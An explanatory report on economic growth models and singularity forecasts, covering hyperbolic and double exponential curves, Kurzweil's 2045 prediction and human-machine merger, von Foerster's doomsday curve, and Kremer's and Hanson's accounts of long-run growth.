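# Economic growth models and the prediction of a singularity through human-machine merger

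## What is a singularity in economic growth, and what is a merger of humans and machines?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technical change becomes so fast, or so alien, that human affairs as we know them do not continue. In an economic singularity, output would grow at an ever higher rate until people could no longer follow what was happening. A human-machine merger would join human minds with computing, either through wearable or implanted devices or by copying minds into computers. Some futurists combine the two ideas. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, who puts the singularity in 2045. Economists have built formal models of runaway growth, but in most of them machines take over work from people without any merger.

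The usual measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. For most of history, its growth was near zero. The Industrial Revolution raised it to more than 2% a year, according to *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of economic research on advanced AI. People who predict a singularity expect growth to accelerate beyond this rate.

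### Growth curves

In this report, explosive growth means growth in gross world product (GWP) of 30% a year or more. At 30%, output doubles in about two years and eight months, compared with 35 years at 2%. It grows almost fourteenfold in a decade, while at 2% it grows about sevenfold in a century.

Growth at a steady 2% and growth at a steady 30% are both exponential because the growth rate is constant, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. In superexponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising. Only some superexponential curves reach a mathematical singularity.

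A hyperbola is the simplest curve that grows to infinity by a finite date. Suppose output at time t is C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is some future date. The growth rate is then 1/(T − t), which is 5% a year twenty years before T, 10% ten years before, and 100% one year before. Output doubles in the first ten of those twenty years, again in the next five, and again in the next two and a half. Infinitely many doublings occur before T, and the date T, when the formula divides by zero, is called a finite-time singularity.

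Double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, also speeds up without limit, but output stays finite at every date. The table compares three economies that all start at 2% growth. The two accelerating economies are set to reach 4% in year 25.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic (T = year 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 25 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
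| 40 | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 45 | 2% | 7% | 20% |
| 49 | 2% | 8% | 100% |
| 100 | 2% | 32% | no value |

For the first 25 years, a statistician with ordinary noisy data could hardly tell the two accelerating economies apart. Twenty-four years after that, one is growing at 8% and the other at 100%.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains why discussions often skip the double exponential. Economists usually write the growth of technology, A, as dA/dt = kA^r, where k is a constant and r measures returns. With r = 1, doubling the technology doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. With r below 1 growth is slower than exponential, and with r above 1 it is hyperbolic. Every superexponential case of this equation therefore has a singularity, which excludes the double exponential. If the right-hand side is A log A instead, the solution is a double exponential.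 Ord finds this form plausible when, for example, A is the number of researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because ideas spill over only weakly from one researcher to another.

Growth reaches a singularity if and only if its doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. On the hyperbola above, they shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and the sum never exceeds 2. On Ord's double exponential, they shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum grows without limit. Rising growth rates alone therefore don't show that a singularity is coming. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the measure accelerates forever without reaching a singularity.

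Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual, weaker claim is that a hyperbola may fit the path better than an exponential over a long stretch, before some limit slows growth. Exponential growth likewise describes an animal population well until crowding sets in. Trammell and Korinek take a similar view. They call it a "Type I growth explosion" when the growth rate rises without bound and a "Type II" when output becomes infinite in finite time. They note that basic physics seems to rule out Type II, but that it also rules out eternal exponential growth. The interesting quantity is the number of doublings before land, energy or something else limits growth.

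In everyday usage, people now call any rapid take-off of AI "the Singularity", whether or not the growth curve has one, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, but he described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, and exponential curves have no singularities. *From AGI to ASI* reserves true singularities for hyperbolic growth, which is slightly too narrow, since Ord lists other curves that have them, such as the solution of dA/dt = A(log A)².

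### What output depends on

A curve describes a path without explaining it. For an explanation economists start from a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. With Y for output, K for capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L for labour, Trammell and Korinek write

Y = F(AK, BL)

where A and B stand for technology. A rise in A makes each machine count for more, and a rise in B makes each worker count for more. They assume constant returns to scale: a second Earth with the same workers and the same machines would double output.

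How much one input can raise output by itself depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because an extra left shoe is useless without a right one and people want equal numbers of each whatever the prices. With perfect substitutes the elasticity is infinite, and firms buy only whichever input is cheaper.

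The effect of extra capital on output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. If capital and labour start out equally important, and capital grows a hundredfold while labour stays fixed, an elasticity of 0.5 means that output roughly doubles, and no amount of additional capital can take it past double. When the elasticity is below 1, each input is essential and the scarcer one limits output. With an elasticity of 1, the same increase in capital raises output tenfold. At 2 output rises about thirtyfold, and with perfect substitution about fiftyfold.

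According to Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a later version of their survey, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is no higher than 1 today. Sustained growth has therefore needed a rising B, meaning better technology that makes workers more productive, and not just more machines. They consider the central question about AI to be whether it will make capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth.

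### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about ever faster technical progress, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The remark follows a description of von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing science. It includes no date or equation and does not mention intelligent machines.

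In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and in this "intelligence explosion" human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what someone had estimated the economist J. M. Keynes was worth to the world, though he was unsure whether its value would be positive or negative.

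Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to a necessary cause, the creation of something smarter than humans. By his own account, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put the idea into print in the magazine *Omni* the following January. He thought von Neumann had meant something slightly different. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that technical progress without such a creation would bring only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. On this view, explosive growth alone would not count as a singularity.

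The 1993 essay lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- researchers build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as such an entity;
- interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

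The first three depend largely on computer hardware. Based on its progress, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge grouped networks and interfaces together as "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely that this was a much easier route than pure AI, since the hardest problems of development have already been solved in humans. His proposals ranged from chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a computer to direct connections with the nervous system. He thought a link of only 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients who otherwise had to pick from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might yield about a million bits per second, but it would require placing an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones looked so much harder that he suggested experiments on animal embryos,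 whose brains could grow around the connection. Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was safer than pure AI, but he ended up unsure, and one of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite.

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings that authors have given the word "singularity": accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, the inflexion point where growth starts to slow, and infinite progress in finite time. Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find the last meaning plausible, but critics have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because of its name.

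The three main groupings in Sandberg's list describe different things. Accelerating change concerns the shape of a curve, and it could occur even if no machine were smarter than a person. An intelligence explosion is a specific cause, Good's loop in which machines design better machines. A prediction horizon is a point in the future beyond which present knowledge supports no useful forecast. Vinge expected one because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. In a toy model, Sandberg shows that superintelligence could arrive without acceleration if human intelligence stayed constant while machine intelligence rose linearly and eventually surpassed it. Observers might still be startled, because people notice small differences in intelligence near their own level but miss large ones far below it.

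### Three degrees of merger

"Merger" is used almost as loosely. In its weakest sense, it covers people who work closely with tools that stay outside the body. Good expected such pairings to produce the best intellectual feats until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy in routine calculation and the human supplying imagination. He called them "biomechanical", which he preferred to the fashionable "symbiotic". Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. This is augmentation, which improves what a person can do at a task the person still performs. If augmentation counts as merger, the merger happened decades ago and there is nothing left to predict.

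A brain-computer interface (BCI) goes further by linking the brain to a computer through a device that reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it. An implanted BCI is a form of enhancement, meaning augmentation that changes the body or brain. Vinge's biological route is also enhancement, but it is not a merger because no machine joins the mind. A BCI lets more information pass between a person and a computer, but the person still has a single brain, which learns at its own pace and which nobody can duplicate.

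Whole brain emulation removes that limit. An emulation, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em", is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Because it is software, its owner could copy it or run it on faster hardware, which makes it more like AI than an implant in a growth model. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, judges that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental capital can be copied fairly cheaply, and he names AI and brain emulation as ways of getting there. In the production function, an interface would raise B, the productivity of each worker, while cheap emulation would let people manufacture L.

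The growth claim is that GWP will grow at a rising rate, past 30% a year, and keep accelerating until some limit stops it. The merger claim is that joining human minds with computing will either drive this growth or let people keep up with it. The two claims need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other. Good predicted an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence behind, and brain implants could become widespread while the economy still grows at 2% a year.

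## How does Kurzweil get from exponential trends to a merger by 2045?

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates the falling price of computing to a point where machines far exceed human brains in raw calculation. He bases this extrapolation on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues separately that people will connect themselves to those machines.

### The law of accelerating returns

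*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods for the next stage to use, so progress speeds up. Engineers design new computers on existing computers, for example. Success also attracts resources. As computing gets cheaper and more useful, people spend more on it, which speeds up progress further. Progress with any one method follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then flattens as the method reaches its limits. A new method then takes over, and the overall trend continues.

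Kurzweil's best evidence is the price of computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by speed per $1,000. They span five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar kept growing through each change of method, and the growth sped up. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the fifth method. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

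He then extends the law to technology as a whole, claiming that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, doubles every decade. The twenty-first century should therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure comes from crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000. The bigger problem is that nobody has a unit for measuring paradigm shifts, as they do for computer speed per dollar.

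Sandberg recounts a dispute on this point between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who had collected evolutionary turning points from various sources. Modis assumed that a turning point adds more complexity the sooner the next one follows. He found that a single enormous S-curve fit the data best, with the present about halfway along, where growth starts to slow. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade. Modis responded by attacking the independence of the data, Kurzweil's method and the general assumption that technological growth is accelerating.

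Several lists of milestones support one another only if their compilers worked independently. Memory also biases the lists, as Sandberg notes, because people have more records of recent times and find recent events more dramatic. Milestones therefore tend to cluster near the present, which looks like acceleration on a plot. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* similarly criticizes Kurzweil's technology charts for leaving out the many technologies that haven't followed the law.

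Kurzweil doesn't expect a slowdown soon because he thinks individual methods follow S-curves but the sequence of methods does not. He also thinks the physical limits are far off. He estimates that a kilogram of well-organised matter could perform 10^42 calculations per second while producing little heat, compared with 10^16 for a human brain. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks computing must soon reach its limits. It doesn't make his milestones good evidence against a slowdown, because the first half of an S-curve is nearly exponential and we can't tell from a short list of chosen events which half we are in. But the 2045 date depends only on the trend in computing, not on the milestones.

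### The equations

Kurzweil put the law into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is computing power per unit of cost. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

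Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). This is ordinary exponential growth. In this form of the model, using better tools to build better tools produces only a constant growth rate.

The acceleration comes from the second premise. Let N be the resources that people devote to computing, and suppose that N grows exponentially at rate k. Knowledge now grows in proportion to both N and V, and with the constants collected into c,

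dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W

The growth rate of W is c·e^(kt), which itself grows exponentially, so W follows a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

This is finite at every date. Kurzweil knows it and said in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". (The formula he gave that year contained a slip. It simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises in a straight line.)

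Sandberg asks why resources (N) should grow at a fixed rate regardless of what happens to knowledge (W). Kurzweil himself assumes that success attracts resources. If resources grew in proportion to knowledge, the equation would become dW/dt = cW², whose solution is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's equation has no finite-time singularity because it leaves out this feedback.

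Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put strong feedback in. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, so that V = e^W. While a fixed number of humans do the research, W rises steadily and computers follow a regular Moore's law. Once computers do the research, dW/dt = e^W, and W becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced this with

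dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

If x starts at 1, the solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. The singularity occurs at t = 1 with an exponent of 2, at t = 10 with an exponent of 1.1, and at t = 100 with an exponent of 1.01.

Kurzweil replied, in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, that an exponent above 1 is hard to justify on theoretical grounds. He preferred a weaker feedback, modelled on the value of a network. Doubling the size of the internet makes it more useful to each user, but not twice as useful. He therefore took the value to each of n users as log n and the total value as n log n, whereas Bob Metcalfe had proposed n² for the total. Such a term gives dW/dt = W + W log W, whose solution is again a double exponential. He added that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and that the data fit a double exponential.

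These replies are weaker than they look. Finite resources rule out infinite knowledge, but as Ord noted, growth could still be hyperbolic for a long time before they run short. A network's value to its users also differs from the speed at which researchers make discoveries. And Kurzweil grants in the appendix that innovations generally multiply computing power, as Moravec assumes, and calls his own additive version conservative. That leaves only the data for choosing between a double exponential and a hyperbola, and the two can look alike for decades.

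### Why 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil picks a date by comparing the computing power the world produces in a year with the capacity of all human brains, because no date in his equations is special.

Kurzweil starts with estimates of the computing power of parts of the brain. Moravec estimated that the retina detects edges and motion ten million times a second and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the relevant part of the retina, so scaling by weight gives roughly 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Similar reasoning about hearing and the cerebellum gives 10^14 to 10^15. Kurzweil uses 10^16 per brain to be cautious, which gives 10^26 for ten billion people.

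| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17, or 10^20 with specialised chips and idle machines | 10^26 |
| World spending on computing per year | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Computing power produced per year | 10^26 to 10^29 | 10^35 |
| Compared with all human brains | 1 to 1,000 times | 1 billion times |

Kurzweil rejects the early 2030s as the date of the singularity because machines would then only match all human brains, which "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". His only reason for choosing 2045 is that he expects machines to exceed that level a billionfold by then, which he does consider a profound expansion.

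AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) objects that the threshold is arbitrary. The date when machines exceed humanity a billionfold might be an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened, but it is unclear why machines equal to all of humanity would not already disrupt the 2030s. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with the standing stock of brains, though this matters little if hardware lasts only a few years. Software is a more serious gap. Kurzweil agrees that hardware isn't enough and expects brain research to supply the software. He expects human-level hardware to cost $1,000 by about 2020 and the matching software to arrive about a decade later. He bases the software date on the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases, which he says double about every year, but neither measures how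 close researchers are to understanding how a brain thinks.

His figures don't quite agree with each other either. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century computers reaches 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2049. For 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10^24, which would make the year's production 24 million times human capacity. The threshold is so arbitrary that the discrepancy hardly matters, but it is a reason not to treat 2045 as the result of a precise calculation.

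Kurzweil argues that the date would change little even if he has underestimated how much computation the brain needs. If the brain needs a thousand times more than he thinks, the Singularity is delayed by only eight years, and if it needs a billion times more, by about 21. Those short delays depend on the growth rate continuing to rise. In remarks on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he puts the gain in computation per dollar since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold. His fitted double exponential formula implies about 500 quadrillion-fold by 2024, so it ran two or three years ahead of events, which is a good result for such a long extrapolation. But the NZ Herald describes the chart he now shows to journalists as a diagonal line that rises steadily over 85 years. If that line is straight on a logarithmic scale, growth has been ordinary exponential, with a doubling time of about 18 months. At that rate,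 computing per dollar would grow about 15,000-fold from 2024 to 2045, compared with 100 million-fold under the double exponential formula.

### From faster machines to merged people

The calculation so far doesn't involve a merger, because the billionfold figure counts the computers that factories produce in a year, whether or not any are implanted in people. Kurzweil calls this computing the nonbiological portion of "our" intelligence because it derives from human civilisation. By that definition, humanity could merge with computers even if every computer stayed in a data centre. His stronger claim, about individual brains, needs a separate argument.

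A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, each performing some 200 calculations per second, and Kurzweil thinks genetic engineering won't change this much. Machines keep getting faster, and they can share a skill by copying it, whereas every person who wants to know French has to learn it. He therefore expects machines to overtake people and then improve their own designs. In a Q&A about his 2005 book, he places the Singularity at the point where "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow" technical progress. He thinks a person whose brain includes the new hardware could still follow, because that person's intelligence would grow as the hardware improves.

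Kurzweil expected the merger to rely on nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, which he predicted would arrive by about 2030. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate wirelessly with one another and with outside computers. They could make neurons fire or stop them from firing. For virtual reality, they would block the signals from the eyes, ears and skin and substitute others. For enhancement, they would add to the brain's own connections and link the brain to AI. Kurzweil prefers nanobots to surgical implants because they would need no operation, could leave on command, and could work in billions of places at once. As evidence that electronics can communicate with neurons, he cites transistors at the Max Planck Institute that could detect or trigger the firing of a nearby neuron, which scientists used to control the movements of a living leech. He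 saw size and cost as the main remaining obstacles. Today's brain-computer interfaces still rely on electrodes.

One can doubt the argument even if the nanobots work. If the biological part of a merged mind has to understand each step, the whole mind can work no faster than that part can follow. If it doesn't, the machine part does the thinking, and it is unclear how the merged person differs from someone who owns a very good machine. Kurzweil leans toward the second case, since he expects the nonbiological part to predominate in the 2030s.

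He also says little about why people would accept the devices. His economic argument is that competition forces companies and nations to build more intelligent technology, but this supports building better machines whether or not they are in people's bodies. He expects some people to stay unenhanced, and predicts that superhuman intelligences will devote a trivial part of their powers to serving them. If unenhanced people can live that comfortably, they have less reason to merge than his prediction requires.

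Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, keeps the same dates. He stands by his 2005 predictions, including human-level AI by 2029, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. But his publisher, Penguin, now describes the Singularity as connecting brains directly to AI by 2045, which it says will enhance our intelligence "a millionfold". In 2005 he based the date on the yearly production of computing, which doesn't show when brains will be connected to AI.

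### The economic forecast

The 2001 essay also makes claims about the economy that people can now check. Kurzweil argued that US productivity growth, which had risen from 1.6% a year before 1994 to 2.4% afterwards, was entering the steep part of its curve. He wrote that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. He said policy makers then treated 3.5% a year as a safe maximum, and doubling from that rate gives 7% in 2011, 14% in 2021 and explosive growth of 30% soon after 2030. He also expected that recessions would probably be shallow and short, and that falling technology prices would hold inflation down. Speech-recognition software, for instance, had fallen from $5,000 in 1985 to $50 in 2000 while getting much better.

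*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, compares the forecast with the record. Between 2002 and 2024, annual US growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the 1930s came between those two years. Later reprints of the essay leave out the paragraph about 3.5% growth. Technology kept getting cheaper, but this did not eliminate inflation, and US consumer prices rose by about 8% in 2022.

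Kurzweil concedes in the 2024 book, which FAI quotes at length, that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s. He argues that the statistics omit most of the value of information technology. The computer he used as a student cost MIT $3.1 million in 1963, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful adds a few hundred dollars to GDP. He values free services by multiplying the time people spend on them by the minimum wage. By this measure, Americans get over $1 trillion in value a year from social media, which earns only about $36 billion in advertising.

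Even if the trillion is right, it is less than 5% of US output in 2020, and spread over fifteen years it adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. The true gain must be smaller, because people used to spend their social media hours on other pastimes they valued. Counting missed improvements in quality doesn't help Kurzweil's argument much either. In 2001 he cited estimates that official figures missed at least one percentage point a year of improvement in existing goods, but a constant error of that size makes growth higher in every decade without making it accelerate. For the law to hold in the economy as a whole, the error would have to keep growing. FAI suggests a simpler explanation, which is that people are willing to pay less for each further tenfold gain in computing power. So far, exponential progress in computing has not brought accelerating economic growth.

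### His record, and the 2029 date

Kurzweil claims that 86% of his 147 predictions since the 1990s were accurate, a figure that *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* repeats. He graded the predictions himself and could have interpreted them generously. Several of the dated predictions in his writings are specific enough for others to judge.

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer performs 10^16 calculations per second | 2005 | about 2010 | Right, in 2011 |
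| Computers disappear into glasses and clothing | 2001 | 2010 | Wrong |
| Computers read and understand documents | 2001 | 2010s | Right, a few years late |
| Biotechnology can overcome most major diseases | 2005 | 2010s | Wrong |
| Technology can return him to a biological age of 40 | 2009 | 2024 | Wrong |
| Scientists have effective models of the whole brain | 2005 | mid-2020s | Wrong |

The rejuvenation forecast comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which also reports Kurzweil's latest forecast on ageing, that from 2029 diligent people will gain back at least a year of life expectancy for each year they live. Six forecasts are too few to give a meaningful success rate, but the successful ones concern what computers can do, and the biological ones all failed. A merger using nanobots depends on biology and miniature machinery at least as much as on computing.

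Human-level AI by 2029 is Kurzweil's most successful long-range forecast so far. He made it in 1999 by extrapolating computing power, and his criterion was a valid Turing test, in which a machine passes for a human in conversation. In January 2026, FAI noted that the forecast for "strong AGI" on the forecasting platform Metaculus was 2033 and that the AI Futures Model projected fully automated coders by 2031. Some FAI scholars thought that existing systems already met looser definitions. Kurzweil's date is therefore on the early side of current forecasts but no longer eccentric, and progress during 2026 has made it more plausible.

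AI has not, however, developed as Kurzweil expected. In his article for The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he predicted that the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology would come around 2025, before strong AI in 2029. Nanobots would help by scanning living brains in enough detail for engineers to copy their methods. Developers have instead trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, without such scans. Human-level AI may therefore appear before people have the nanobots to merge with it. Kurzweil allowed for this order in the same article, suggesting that strong AI could solve the remaining design problems of nanotechnology. In that case, the merger would come only after machines had overtaken people, and people would depend on the machines to invent the technology for it.

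## Does the long history of growth point to a singularity?

Kurzweil's evidence comes mostly from twentieth-century computers. Other researchers have looked for a singularity in much longer records of world population and output. Both have grown faster, on average, as they have become larger. This acceleration could continue if a single process caused it, but if it came from a few separate revolutions, there is much less to extrapolate from. None of the models in this section involves merging people with machines, so they are relevant only to the claim about growth.

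### A doomsday on Friday the 13th

In 1960 three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois announced that world population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted the curve

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

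where N is population, t is the year and t₀ is the date of the singularity. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. With k so close to 1, this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola C/(T − t). The precise day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The formula stayed close to the actual population for decades, but is now far too high. For 1960, when 66.87 years remained, it gives 1.79 × 10^11 / 66.87^0.99, or 2.8 billion people, compared with an actual population of about 3.0 billion. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion, when there were about 5.3 billion people, so population ran slightly ahead of the doomsday curve for those thirty years. By 2000 the curve was ahead, at 6.9 billion compared with about 6.1 billion people. At the start of 2025, with 1.87 years remaining, it gives 96 billion, almost twelve times the actual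 8.2 billion.

Population models at the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate in more ways, so it may get better at feeding itself and grow even faster. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. To avert it, they recommended limiting families to a little over two children, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult to arrange.

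### When and why the curve failed

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) repeated the exercise with data up to 2023, plotting 1/N instead of N, where N is the human population. On this plot a hyperbola becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity, so departures are easy to see. From about 1700 to 2000 the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it.

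The fit also fails in the other direction. Between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially, multiplying by 2.7 about every 2,800 years. Growth then accelerated gently until about 1700, along a curve that has its own singularity in 3130. Someone who extrapolated that curve in 1700 would have predicted a date eleven centuries later than von Foerster's, so the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I holds only for someone who already knew which curve to use.

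Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because population and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to each other from 1700 to 2000. This is weak evidence of what started the change, since coal mattered little to the world economy before the nineteenth century. He attributes the recent slowdown to the human lifespan. When population follows a hyperbola, the time it would take to grow by a factor of 2.7 at its current rate equals the time left before the singularity. Once this time falls to about the length of a human life, he argues, growth can't accelerate any further.

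His replacement curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. World population was 8.06 billion in 2023 in the series he uses and has been growing by about 70 million a year, so it already passed the predicted maximum around the end of 2025. The United Nations expects population to peak in the mid-2080s.

Falling birth rates explain the slowdown more directly. Women worldwide had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to figures Roodman (2020) cites in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Family size fell close to what von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended, without any worldwide system of control. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

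### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's curve had only a loose theory behind it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer supplied a better one, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. One part of his theory is about food and the other is about ideas.

Let P be population and A the level of technology. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before, so output is

Y = A·P^a

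with a between 0 and 1. Output per person is then A·P^(a−1), which falls as population rises. Following the eighteenth-century economist Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that people have more surviving children whenever income exceeds subsistence, until population growth brings it back down. If subsistence income is m, population settles where A·P^(a−1) = m, which gives

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−a))

Better technology therefore produces more people but leaves them no richer. Population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology, so if a is one half, doubling the technology quadruples the population.

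The second part concerns where technology comes from. Suppose each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and technology grows at a rate g·P. Putting the two parts together,

(dP/dt)/P = [g/(1−a)]·P

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, so population at time t is C/(T − t), where C = (1−a)/g. This hyperbola is von Foerster's curve, which therefore follows from two fairly plausible assumptions about farming and invention.

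Kremer tested this on population estimates reaching back a million years. If the growth rate is proportional to P^B, where P is population, the theory predicts that B is 1. He estimated 1.03 in one version of the test and 1.22 in another. Roodman objects that Kremer's statistical method doesn't account for how a shock in one decade, such as a plague, changes growth in all later decades. His own method gives a B for population of about half Kremer's 1.03, which still implies a singularity because any B above zero does.

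The loop broke at the link between output and population. As countries became richer, parents had fewer children and spent more on each, so higher output raised incomes and schooling instead of population. People kept having new ideas, but the population no longer grew in step with the economy. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person grew at a fairly steady 1.7% a year.

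Biological limits on population growth would have broken the loop anyway. Even populations with very large families rarely grow by more than about 4% a year, and von Foerster's curve passes that rate in 2002. Raising and educating a person also takes two decades, however much money is available.

Machines that do research could restore the feedback between ideas and growth. A richer economy could build more of these machines, which would produce more ideas and make the economy richer still. The number of machines can grow much faster than the human population, so the biological limit wouldn't apply. Whether this would produce runaway growth depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which the simple version of Kremer's model leaves out.

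### Three modes instead of one curve

Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of separate eras, each with steady exponential growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models world output over two million years. He starts from estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long and replaces the oldest ones with other figures. His preferred model has three modes:

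| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

A new growth mode starts as a tiny, fast-growing sector inside the old economy, and total growth barely changes until that sector has become large. Hanson suggests that a mode may need the economy to reach a minimum size or level of technology before it can begin. Farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labour. Industry took over slowly because it helped farming, and farming freed workers for industry.

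The three-mode model misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the model has eight adjustable numbers to fit 54 data points, while a hyperbola has two or three, and a curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better.

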